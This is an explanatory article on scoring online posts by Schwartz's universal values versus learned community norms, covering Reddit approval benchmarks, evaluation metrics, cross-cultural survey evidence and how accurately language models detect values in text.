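# Universal value taxonomies and community-specific norms in content evaluation

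## What does it mean to evaluate content by values?

Online platforms evaluate content whenever they give a post or comment a score or label that decides what happens to it next. Software does most of this work, and it needs a standard to follow. Researchers have tried two kinds. One is a universal taxonomy, a fixed list of values intended to apply to people in all societies. Researchers often use the list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who named ten basic values in 1992 and, with colleagues, nineteen in 2012. The other is local and consists of whatever the members of a particular community approve of, so far as a model can learn it from their behaviour.

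The most familiar task is ranking a feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, uses the term "recommender system" for software that suggests information to users or determines its "relative order or prominence". The same law defines content moderation as a provider's efforts to detect, identify and address content that is illegal or breaks its terms. A forum can also highlight comments that deserve more readers, or show them to newcomers as examples. Developers of language models do something similar when they score a model's candidate answers, usually with a second program called a reward model. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, suggest that a program able to predict a community's approval could also score these answers. Their benchmark holds 75,000 comments from 15 communities on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based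 forums called subreddits, each with its own members, moderators and rules.

Even a good test for harm can't serve as a test for merit. A moderation filter is right to leave a dull but harmless comment alone, but a highlighting tool would be wrong to select it.

A platform also cannot avoid choosing which values to favour by having no standard. Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement (clicks, shares and likes). *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this already favours some values, mainly enjoyment and novelty, because people click on what excites or provokes them.

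### Values and norms

A value is a general goal or ideal, such as equality, tradition or pleasure, that guides judgement across many situations. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance". A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a particular group or setting, such as "cite a source when you answer" or "no spoilers in titles". Most norms are unwritten. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 Reddit communities, describes norms as informal rules that are hard to grasp without first-hand experience of the group.

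Schwartz distinguishes values from norms by how broadly they apply. Honesty may matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics and among strangers, whereas a norm usually refers to a specific action, object or situation. He adds that people rank their values against one another, which also distinguishes values from norms. The ranking matters because most acts promote some values and work against others. In his example, going to church may promote tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and stimulation. If someone cares about both tradition and pleasure, an observer can learn little about which matters more to them until the two conflict.

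Survey research also provides a practical reason for the separation. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz discusses a well-known scale that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists". One item asks about "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When Clarke and colleagues replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. The scale was measuring the state of the economy along with people's values. Schwartz therefore recommends avoiding items tied to a particular context.

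That advice is sound for a survey but less obviously so for judging comments, because every comment appears in a particular place, and its readers may judge it by the context that Schwartz removes.

The field's terminology is inconsistent, partly because groups can have values too. *Values* (2015), an overview of psychological perspectives, notes that values can be studied in societies and other groups as well as in individuals. Park and colleagues treat a community's values as the deeper ideals behind its norms. For example, a history forum might expect sources because it prizes accuracy. Goyal and colleagues also write of "community values", but they measure votes. Votes are only indirect evidence of a community's ideals, because they directly show approval, and people also upvote jokes, good timing and things they already believed.

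### Three questions about one comment

Evaluating content by values can mean asking whether a post expresses a given value, whether a particular person wants to see it, or whether a particular community would approve of it. Papers on "value alignment" often shift between these questions.

Whether a post expresses a value is a matter of interpretation. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) define value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a given value, and they have people rate it from 0 to 6. Their example is a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater found concern for equality in it, and none found tradition. They disagreed about humility because only some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others. So even this question, which looks the most factual of the three, can lack a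 single right answer.

What people want to see can differ from what they believe in. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention users who want misinformation in their feeds so they know what their friends and family are reading and can talk to them about it. A questionnaire about personal values would not predict this preference. People may also find it hard to report which values drive their choices because, according to Schwartz (2022), they are rarely conscious of how values influence their everyday decisions.

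Community approval means that a group receives a piece of content favourably. Goyal and colleagues treat it as a prediction problem. Given a community, a comment and perhaps the comment it replies to, the task is to predict whether the community as a whole, rather than any individual member, would value the comment.

The answers can diverge widely. Suppose regulars on a gaming forum use the name "Kevin" for anyone who carries valuables into a fight instead of leaving them in the game's bank. A player admits they just lost a month's winnings this way, and someone replies, "Bank your shit, Kevin." Now suppose the same reply appears on a history forum, under a question about why the Medici bank failed.

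- *Expression.* A rater working through Schwartz's nineteen values might give the comment 2 out of 6 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. The words are identical on both forums, so a model that reads only the comment must give it identical scores.
- *Wanting.* This varies from person to person within each forum. One gamer is delighted, and another, who reads the forum with his children, would rather not see the swearing. A historian may laugh at the Medici version and still think it has no business being there.
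- *Approval.* The gaming forum votes the reply to the top of the thread. On the history forum it collects downvotes until a moderator deletes it.

Goyal and colleagues reviewed 150 comments that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had misjudged. They found that it often rejected gaming in-jokes as irrelevant and marked comments down for casual profanity. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it also overrated comments that merely sounded authoritative.

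It takes an extra assumption to get from the values a post expresses to whether a user wants to see it or a community approves of it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer what users want by having a model score each post for each value and letting users choose how much weight each value gets. In one of their tests, Goyal and colleagues infer approval by asking a model whether the values in a comment match the community's priorities. Either inference could be wrong even if the value scores were perfect.

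### A fixed list or local learning

The best argument for a fixed list is that its scores mean the same thing everywhere. A 4 for tradition refers to the same definition whether the post comes from a knitting forum or a political one, so a researcher can compare the two. Scores from separately trained models of local approval have no such common unit. A platform can also show the list to its users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave people nineteen sliders with a definition beside each, though they had to reword some of Schwartz's labels first ("Face" became "Reputation"). A fixed list also needs no local data. Their model worked from the definitions and two hand-coded examples, so it could score posts in a new forum.

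The researchers use Schwartz's list of nineteen values, although another project they cite has catalogued more than two hundred thousand values, rights and duties. They argue that a list doesn't have to name every value if it covers the main ways in which values differ. Schwartz's list also arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. This is an advantage over an unstructured list because a ranking system has to trade values off against each other.

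The case for local learning starts with what the nineteen values leave out, such as knowing who Kevin is. Fitting the values' weights to each forum's votes would help where communities merely have different priorities, but it can't help with the joke. Suppose "haha, good one" also scores 2 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. The gaming forum loves one comment and ignores the other, but any formula that uses only the nineteen scores must make the same prediction for both, whatever its weights, because the scores omit the information that distinguishes them.

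Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that even a comprehensive list may miss values that are culturally specific or especially salient on social media. A model trained on a community's own comments at least has a chance of finding them. It can also learn that a feature counts for a comment in one community and against it in another, as Goyal and colleagues found for several features of language. But this approach is less convenient than using a list because it needs a record of past reactions. The model will also learn to predict whatever earned votes, admirable or not.

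### Scores, models and measures

A Reddit score is a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so 50 upvotes and 8 downvotes give a score of 42. That score may be impressive in a small subreddit and unremarkable in a huge one, so Goyal and colleagues rank comments within each subreddit. They label comments above the 95th percentile "high" and those below the 70th "low", and drop the rest. Out of 1,000 comments, about 50 would be high, 700 low, and 250 dropped. The researchers then draw equal numbers from the high and low groups. The low group includes both comments that members disliked and comments that hardly anyone saw.

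A prompted model is a language model that is given instructions, and perhaps a few examples, without further training. For example, a researcher might show it three labelled comments from a subreddit and ask whether a fourth belongs in the top 5 per cent. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on labelled examples of the task, often thousands, and this changes its internal numerical settings.

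The training data can come from one community or from many. With 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, and a fifth of them held back for testing, a pooled model (which Goyal and colleagues call "global") trains on 60,000 comments and a local model on 4,000. The pooled model has far more language to learn from, but the local model's training data excludes comments from communities with contrary tastes.

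To see how researchers grade such models, take five invented comments and the probability of approval that a model assigns to each:

| Comment | Did the community approve? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.4 |
| C | no | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs of approved and unapproved comments, getting only B and C in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and ordering every pair correctly would give 1.

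A working system also needs a cut-off. If it highlights everything above 0.5, it picks A and C. B is then a false negative, a comment that the community approved of but the system missed, and the false-negative rate is 1/2. Precision, the share of picks that were right, is 1/2. Recall, the share of approved comments that the system found, is also 1/2. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 adds B to the picks and raises F1 to 0.8. AUROC stays at 0.83 because the model still ranks the comments in the same order. A higher F1 may therefore be due only to a better cut-off.

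When a model answers only "yes" or "no", AUROC counts every tie between its answers as half a success. Reducing the scores in the table to yes or no at the 0.5 cut-off lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.58, even though the underlying model is the same. The language models in Goyal and colleagues' benchmark return labels of this kind, while their other classifiers return probabilities, so a gap between the two groups may be partly due to the format of the answers.

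Value expression needs different measures because the ratings run from 0 to 6. One is mean absolute error, the average distance between two sets of ratings. If readers give a post 4, 0 and 2 on three values and a model gives it 3, 1 and 2, the errors are 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.67. A model can have a low mean absolute error without detecting any of the values in a post. Suppose readers rate a post 4 on one value, 2 on another and 0 on the other seventeen. A model that answers 0 every time has a mean absolute error of only 6/19, about 0.32.

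Rank correlation compares the order of ratings and ignores their size. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. Suppose one reader rates a post 6, 4, 2 and 0 on four values. A second reader who gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 differs from the first by 1.5 points on average, but their rank correlation is 1. A third reader who gives 6, 2, 4 and 0 differs from the first by only 1 point on average but has swapped two values, so Spearman's version of the measure drops to 0.8. Kendall's version compares each pair of values. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

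Epstein and colleagues use Spearman's correlation but warn that it understates agreement on posts with little value content. If two readers each find a faint trace of just one value, but a different one, their ratings agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet the correlation is slightly below zero. If neither reader finds any values, the correlation is undefined, so the post is left out of the average even though the readers agree perfectly.

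## In what sense are Schwartz's values universal?

Schwartz set out to find a list of values that people in every society would recognise. Whether he succeeded depends on what "universal" means, and it could mean at least four things:

- People everywhere distinguish the same values.
- The same values go together, and the same ones conflict, in every society.
- Societies agree about which values matter most.
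- People agree about which texts express which values.

Schwartz and his colleagues have gathered a lot of evidence on all of these claims except the one about texts. People answering their questionnaires report what matters in their own lives and don't interpret posts, so whether people agree on how to interpret texts is a separate empirical question.

### Ten values, then nineteen

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz starts from three problems that every society has to deal with, rather than from what people say they value. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. He thinks people turn these needs into goals they can talk about, which are values. Conformity, for example, comes from the need for smooth interaction and group survival, because a group will struggle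 if its members act on every impulse that might hurt someone.

The number of values in Schwartz's theory has grown. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* reported the same seven types in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) listed ten, which Schwartz tested in 20 countries with a 56-item survey. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of motivations into nineteen values and tested them with 57 items on 6,059 people in ten countries.

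They wanted a finer list because broad values can hide differences. In a study they cite of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but concern for personal security did not predict that view.

| Broad group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation |
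| *On the border* | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
| *On the border* | | Face |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
| *On the border* | | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |

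Benevolence here means concern for people one is close to, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Face means protecting one's public image.

The rows list the broad groups in their order around the value circle, where the last group is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motive. For instance, hedonism and stimulation both involve wanting pleasant excitement. Values on opposite sides conflict because one action can rarely serve both. Going to church serves tradition but sacrifices some stimulation, and pursuing personal success can leave less time for people who need help. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

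Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange with no natural boundary. There is therefore no single correct number of values, and Schwartz and colleagues say that researchers can use nineteen, ten, four or even two, depending on how much detail they need. A platform that gives its users nineteen sliders could switch to four and still follow the theory.

To test the circle, researchers ask people how important each item is to them and calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of items correlate. Software then places the items on a flat map, with strongly correlated items close together. If Schwartz is right, the items for each value will cluster in their own region, and the regions will form a ring in the order he predicted.

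### How the questionnaire works

The 1992 survey asked people to rate abstract terms such as "social order" as guiding principles in their lives. This worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) describes the latest version, which has 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people, three for each value. A portrait from the 2012 version reads "Being creative is important to him." Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and the word "values" never appears. Four of the six options are on the "like me" side because most people think most values are good, and the extra options allow finer distinctions there.

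People also use the scale differently. Some give high marks to nearly everything, so a raw 5 from one person may mean less than a raw 4 from another. Researchers correct for this by subtracting each person's own average from each of their scores, which they call centring. Here is a simplified example with two invented people and only four values. (The real calculation uses the average of all 57 answers.)

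| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | |
| Ben, raw | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, centred | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | |

Ana's raw score for tradition is higher than Ben's, but tradition is Ben's top priority and only average among Ana's values. A feed that used raw scores to decide who sees more traditional content would wrongly choose Ana.

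Each person's centred scores always average zero, so if Ana cares more than Ben about every value, the scores can't show it. Schwartz can accept this because his theory is about people's priorities among values.

### Do people distinguish the same values?

Schwartz's ten values mostly recur across cultures, although the strength of the evidence depends on how strict a test one applies. By 1994 Schwartz had data from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mainly schoolteachers and university students. For each sample, he mapped specific value items by how closely people's ratings of them correlated, then checked whether the items for each of the ten values formed a separate region. All ten did so in only 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight values were separate and the other two ran together. Schwartz points out that neighbouring values should sometimes run together if they form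 a continuum. When he also counted a value as present if it shared a region with a neighbour, all ten appeared in 84% of samples. This looser test is reasonable given his theory, but it is much easier to meet.

The larger 2022 study covered 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. If three portraits all measure the same value, people's answers to them should rise and fall together. The answers did this adequately in at least 41 of the 49 groups for 15 of the 19 values, but in only four groups for humility. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest this may be unavoidable, because humility lies between restraining oneself and putting others first, and no set of similar sentences can capture both.

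People also differed in how finely they distinguished kinds of self-interest. Achievement, power over people and power through resources separated cleanly in only 22 of the 49 populations, and tended to separate better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that where resources are scarce, pursuing one's own interests matters more and the differences between ways of doing it matter less.

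All of this concerns how people respond to items a researcher gives them. It doesn't show that they would come up with the same values unprompted.

### Is the circle the same everywhere?

The two main oppositions are nearly universal. In the 1994 data, openness to change stood opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement stood opposite self-transcendence in 94.

The evidence for the exact order of the ten values is weaker. Schwartz counted how many times he would have to swap neighbouring values to turn each sample's circle into the theoretical one. Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 swaps, far fewer than a random order would need. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Schwartz concluded that the precise order of all ten values is not universal.

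The 2012 study found a more systematic error. The theory placed universalism next to self-direction, with benevolence further around the circle, but in all 15 samples universalism and benevolence largely swapped places. By the time Schwartz and Cieciuch published their study of 49 populations ten years later, the theory put benevolence next to self-direction, as the 2012 data had suggested. They reported that the average map of those populations reproduced the theoretical order perfectly. Revising a theory and testing it on new people is legitimate, but the perfect match supports only the revised order.

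The match is also with an average across populations. Taken one by one, 40 of the 49 populations fitted well on both dimensions of the map. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not fit on one dimension.

### Do societies rank the values alike?

Two societies could share Schwartz's whole circle of values and still disagree about which ones matter most. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked at rankings in 63 nations, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56, and students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first and power last. Self-direction and universalism were close behind benevolence, and tradition and stimulation were near the bottom.

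They then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

These figures slightly overstate the agreement. Each correlation compares only ten numbers, so one extreme score can have a large effect. In the 2022 data, the two kinds of power have typical centred scores of about −1.3 and −1.4, while the next lowest value, tradition, is at −0.7. If everyone rates power far below everything else, that alone raises the correlation. A rank correlation is less sensitive to this, and for the students its median was 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary correlation.

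High correlations also don't rule out real disagreement. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Students cared more about pleasure and independence, and teachers cared more about security and tradition.

The clearest exception to the common ranking comes from Africa. In every Black African sample, people put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The African samples agreed closely with one another, with average correlations above 0.9, so their ranking looks more like a second way of ordering the same values than random error.

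Schwartz and Bardi attribute the common ranking to what societies need to function. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Societies also need people to work and solve problems, which favours self-direction. They tolerate some pursuit of pleasure and success, since people who get nothing for themselves stop contributing. This explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi admit they have no definitive evidence for it.

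*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals' priorities differ substantially even though most societies rank the values similarly on average. A feed that used this common ranking as its default would therefore misrepresent many users' priorities. Even if people did agree on a ranking, their agreement alone would not make it the right one.

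### Did the questionnaire decide the answer?

Schwartz chose the values in advance, so respondents could rate only those he had included. He anticipated this problem and invited researchers in each country to add any values that seemed to be missing, which they did in 19 of the 1994 samples. Nearly all the additions fell in an existing region of the map: chastity under tradition, for example, and cleverness under achievement. The exception was a set of four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Schwartz also used the map to reject one of his own candidates, spirituality, because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples.

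This is a decent reply, but the test was fairly easy to pass. A single added value can't form a region by itself, and the researchers who added values had already seen Schwartz's list. If he had missed something altogether, it would take several new items to make it visible on the map.

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, had 767 online workers write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The workers also took Schwartz's survey. The researchers then looked for words that tended to occur together in the essays and found 16 themes, including family, work, honesty and learning. Some of these were related to Schwartz's values in sensible ways. People who used many religious words, for example, scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But the links were much weaker than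 they would be if the essays and the survey measured the same thing, and the work theme had no appreciable link to any of the ten values.

The essays also seemed to predict behaviour better. Their value themes correlated with 14 of the 27 themes in what people had done that week, while the survey scores correlated with only six. This comparison is weaker than it looks. A correlation counted if it explained just 1% of the variation, and the essays had more chances to reach that threshold, with 16 value themes against the survey's ten values. The value and behaviour themes also shared some words, such as "child". Boyd and colleagues removed shared words when they repeated the exercise on the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, and the pattern held. However, the evidence about both values and behaviour still came from the same updates.

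Boyd and colleagues' stronger point is that people may not describe their values in Schwartz's terms. Asked what guides their life, someone may say "be a good mother". Boyd and colleagues accept that this answer is compatible with Schwartz's list, but it could express benevolence, tradition or both. People write posts in similar language, so someone has to decide which of Schwartz's values a post expresses before the list can be applied.

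Milton Rokeach drew his older list of 36 values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and ordinary words for personality traits. Schwartz reports that a later analysis of Rokeach's items found dimensions close to several of his own, including conformity, self-direction and security. This overlap gives Schwartz's list some support, but it isn't independent evidence because he built his survey on Rokeach's.

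### Comparing countries

Suppose a Finn and a Ghanaian care equally about tradition, but the Finn answers 3 and the Ghanaian 4 because the Finnish translation of a portrait sounds stricter than the English one. A researcher who compared the two countries' averages would mistake the difference in wording for a difference in values.

A questionnaire has scalar invariance if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find scalar invariance for any of the four broad categories of values. They found a weaker property, metric invariance, for every category except self-enhancement, which came close after some adjustments. Metric invariance means that a given change in how much people care about a value shifts their answers by the same amount in every group. Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that researchers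 can compare how countries rank the values and what each value correlates with, but should not compare countries' average scores.

The 21-portrait short version used in the European Social Survey works less well. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies could separate only seven values with it, and even those lacked scalar invariance.

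The wording of survey items can also distort rankings. If the items for power sound unattractive in every language, power will come last everywhere, whatever people think of it. To check for this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value into two half-length surveys, twenty times. The two halves gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.82 after a correction for length. In a separate study of 200 Israeli students, average ratings from the abstract survey and a very different questionnaire correlated at 0.95. So the common ranking probably doesn't depend on the wording of a few items.

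A more serious problem is that the evidence is thin in some places where the theory fits worst. Nearly two-thirds of the participants in the 2012 study were university students, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from sub-Saharan Africa, the Far East or Latin America. The 2022 study improved on this, but it had 6,867 participants from the United States and only two sub-Saharan samples: 400 people in Ghana, with an average age of 23, and 490 in South Africa who answered in English.

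Schwartz and Bardi suspected that the abstract survey partly caused the odd results in countries such as Nigeria and Uganda, where the answers were less reliable. Even with the simpler portraits, which should have helped, results from Ghana and the Philippines did not fit the circle. Larger samples can at least show whether such exceptions are real. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the portraits to 9,590 people in China and found that these measured all nineteen values consistently.

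### Moral Foundations Theory

The best-known alternative to Schwartz's list is probably Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain why moral judgements vary across cultures and political groups. Its classic version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care resembles Schwartz's benevolence, and authority resembles conformity. Sanctity, the sense that some things are pure and others degrading, has no exact equivalent among the nineteen values, although tradition comes close.

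Haidt's list covers what people judge to be right or wrong, while Schwartz's covers what they want from life, including things with no moral content. A holiday photo might score well for stimulation and hedonism but express no moral foundation. This makes Schwartz's list the more natural choice for ranking a whole feed, most of which isn't about morality. Haidt's list has nothing like Schwartz's value circle, but it may be more useful for studying arguments in which people accuse each other of cruelty or betrayal.

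Researchers use Schwartz's theory more often than moral foundations theory. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, counted 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory, ten that used moral foundations, and 13 on filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents. Schwartz's survey includes an item on honouring parents and elders, which he classifies under conformity. Researchers who study filial piety in its own right can examine what the duty involves and how people balance its parts, which a single conformity score would not show.

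## How reliably can Schwartz's values be detected in text?

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people directly how much tradition matters to them. Posts rarely name the values behind them, so a reader or a program has to infer whether a post expresses tradition. Programs can now do this for millions of posts, but researchers can check the results only against the judgments of human readers, who often disagree with each other.

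### From word lists to language models

The simplest programs count words. The Personal Values Dictionary, a 2020 tool that Epstein and colleagues mention among earlier methods, lists words associated with Schwartz's values in Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Word lists are inexpensive and easy to inspect, but a list that contains "church" will count the word both in a hymn and in "I never went to church".

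Later researchers trained models on texts that people had labelled. ValueNet, from 2022, has more than 20,000 short scenarios, each labelled as supporting a value, opposing it or unrelated to it. A series of competitions called ValueEval followed, and the 2023 round used arguments. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, collected 9,324 arguments and had three crowdworkers label each one. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), which describes the winning system, uses whaling as an example. An argument for banning whaling because it wipes out species appeals to the protection of nature, while a defence of whaling as part of many cultures appeals to tradition. Another entry, *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), reached an F1 of 0.48, against 0.42 for the baseline.

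The 2024 round was harder because it used single sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and about half of those sentences express no value. According to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), annotators highlighted the shortest stretch of text that expressed a value, chose one or more of the nineteen values, and marked whether the text described the value as attained or constrained. For example, they would mark protection of nature as constrained in a sentence about a factory poisoning a river.

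Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the competition's official page, gives the winner's overall F1 as 0.39. The winning system did best on protection of nature (0.63) and conformity to rules (0.51). It scored 0.15 on self-direction in thought and zero on humility. Some of this must be due to rarity, since humility appears in only about one sentence in 400. But humility is probably also harder to detect than concern for nature, because it tends to show in what a writer leaves out rather than in explicit words such as "pollution".

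Choosing between "attained" and "constrained" was much easier. The best system scored 0.83 and the baseline 0.81, though there were only two options.

### Have language models solved the problem?

Large language models don't need thousands of labelled sentences, but GPT-4o barely beat the baseline on the 2024 test set. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, gave it the definitions of the values and got 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the baseline.

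Their results also show how easily a test can overstate a model's performance. GPT-3.5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.63 on a validation set in which roughly half the sentences for each value were positive, but 0.23 on the test set. Mishra and Morren suspect that the two sets differed in their values and vocabulary, and the rarity of each value in the test set could by itself explain much of the drop. For example, a detector might find 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. On 300 positive and 300 negative sentences, it would make 210 correct finds and raise 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.78. If the same 300 positives were among 10,000 sentences, the same detector would still make 210 correct finds but raise 970 false alarms, and its F1 would fall to 0.28. Any given value is also rare on an ordinary feed, so a platform should expect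 something like the lower figure.

More recent work on the same data hasn't beaten the 2024 winner. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared small trained models with three much larger prompted ones.

| System | F1 on the 2024 test sentences |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.06 |
| Baseline trained model (BERT) | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.25 |
| Competition winner | 0.39 |
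| Best small trained model in Yeste and Rosso | 0.31 |
| Best prompted model in Yeste and Rosso | 0.24 |

The gap between 0.39 and 0.31 is probably smaller than it looks. The winner's nineteen separate scores average 0.36, so the organisers seem to have combined them in a slightly different way. More importantly, none of the prompted models in the table is among the leading models of late 2026, and Yeste and Rosso gave theirs no examples to learn from. They call the resulting scores a floor.

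Their experiments help explain why the task is hard. In one news article, a minister argues that keeping up living standards requires immigration. A trained model that received only this sentence labelled it as caring. With the whole article and some notes on the definitions, it switched to the annotators' label, societal security. But with the same notes, it also wrongly added that label to another sentence in the article. Giving the models whole articles improved the small trained models on average but made two of the three prompted models clearly worse.

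Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether Schwartz's value circle could improve detection. They adjusted a trained model's answers so that neighbouring values were more likely to appear together and opposite values less likely. F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294. The adjusted answers fitted the circle better, and a randomly ordered circle gave no such improvement. This is only weak support for Schwartz's theory because the measure of fit also came from his circle, so an adjustment towards the circle was always likely to improve it.

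Language models do far better on an easier version of the task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to pick which of Schwartz's original ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models averaged 68% accuracy, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, reached 86%. In about half of the errors, the models chose a neighbouring value, twice as many as their general preferences for certain labels would produce. The most lopsided confusion was between universalism and benevolence, the two values about other people's welfare. The models labelled universalism as benevolence 29.5% of the time, but made the reverse error only 2.9% of the time.

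Each of these texts has a main value by design, and the researchers kept only texts on which two other language models had chosen the same one, so 86% is a poor guide to performance on an ordinary feed. Even on texts this clear, two people working independently chose the same value only 62% of the time.

### Value profiles of subreddits

Errors on single posts may matter less when a researcher wants a community's average. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2025) profiled nearly 12,000 subreddits this way in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. The abstract gives the number of labelled posts as over nine million, but the paper's statistics list 8,888,535 posts and comments.

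One study trained two classifiers. The relevance classifier takes the name of a value and a comment, and estimates the probability that the comment expresses the value. If that probability is above 0.5, the stance classifier estimates whether the comment is for or against the value. Averaging over a subreddit's comments gives a relevance score and a stance score for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The stance score is useful because a forum for priests and a forum for people who have left the church might both discuss tradition often but hold opposite views of it.

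The relevance classifier had an F1 of 0.76 on ValueNet and a set of labelled arguments. Because those texts don't look much like Reddit, Borenstein and colleagues also tested it on Reddit content. Three of them ranked sets of three posts or comments by how strongly each expressed a given value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63, and the classifier's ranking correlated with their average at 0.51. This test was fairly generous because each set contained one item that the classifier scored high, one middling and one low, while many items in real forums differ by less.

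Two annotators labelled 200 items for stance, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then resolved their disagreements by discussion, and the classifier scored an F1 of 0.72 against the agreed labels. Before that discussion, the annotators had agreed less often than chance would predict on self-direction, although there were only 20 items for that value.

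Some of the mistakes are hard to explain. The relevance classifier rated a question about people's favourite songs to perform live as highly relevant to power. The stance classifier detected support for conformity in a joke about reversing past speed cameras to get fines refunded.

Still, the averages contain some information. Subreddits for US states scored higher on tradition where surveys found more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). But when Borenstein and colleagues compared 32 countries' subreddits with the results of Schwartz's questionnaire, the average correlation across the ten values was −0.03. They suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents, or that people behave differently online. In either case, a country's subreddit is not a good substitute for a survey of its people.

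One of their main findings is that r/vegan has a very negative stance towards conformity. They interpret this as vegans challenging the status quo, which is plausible, but their definition of stance allows another explanation. Annotators had to mark a stance as negative if a sentence described someone disregarding the value, whatever the writer thought about it. The classifier can do the same. It assigned a negative stance on conformity to a comment about a police report of a man beating his girlfriend, presumably because Schwartz's conformity includes restraining impulses that might harm others. The writer was not arguing against restraint. A forum full of posts condemning cruelty to animals could therefore score as hostile to conformity even if its members thought people should restrain themselves more. The same problem might explain why r/monarchism, which one would expect to favor tradition,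 came out negative on it.

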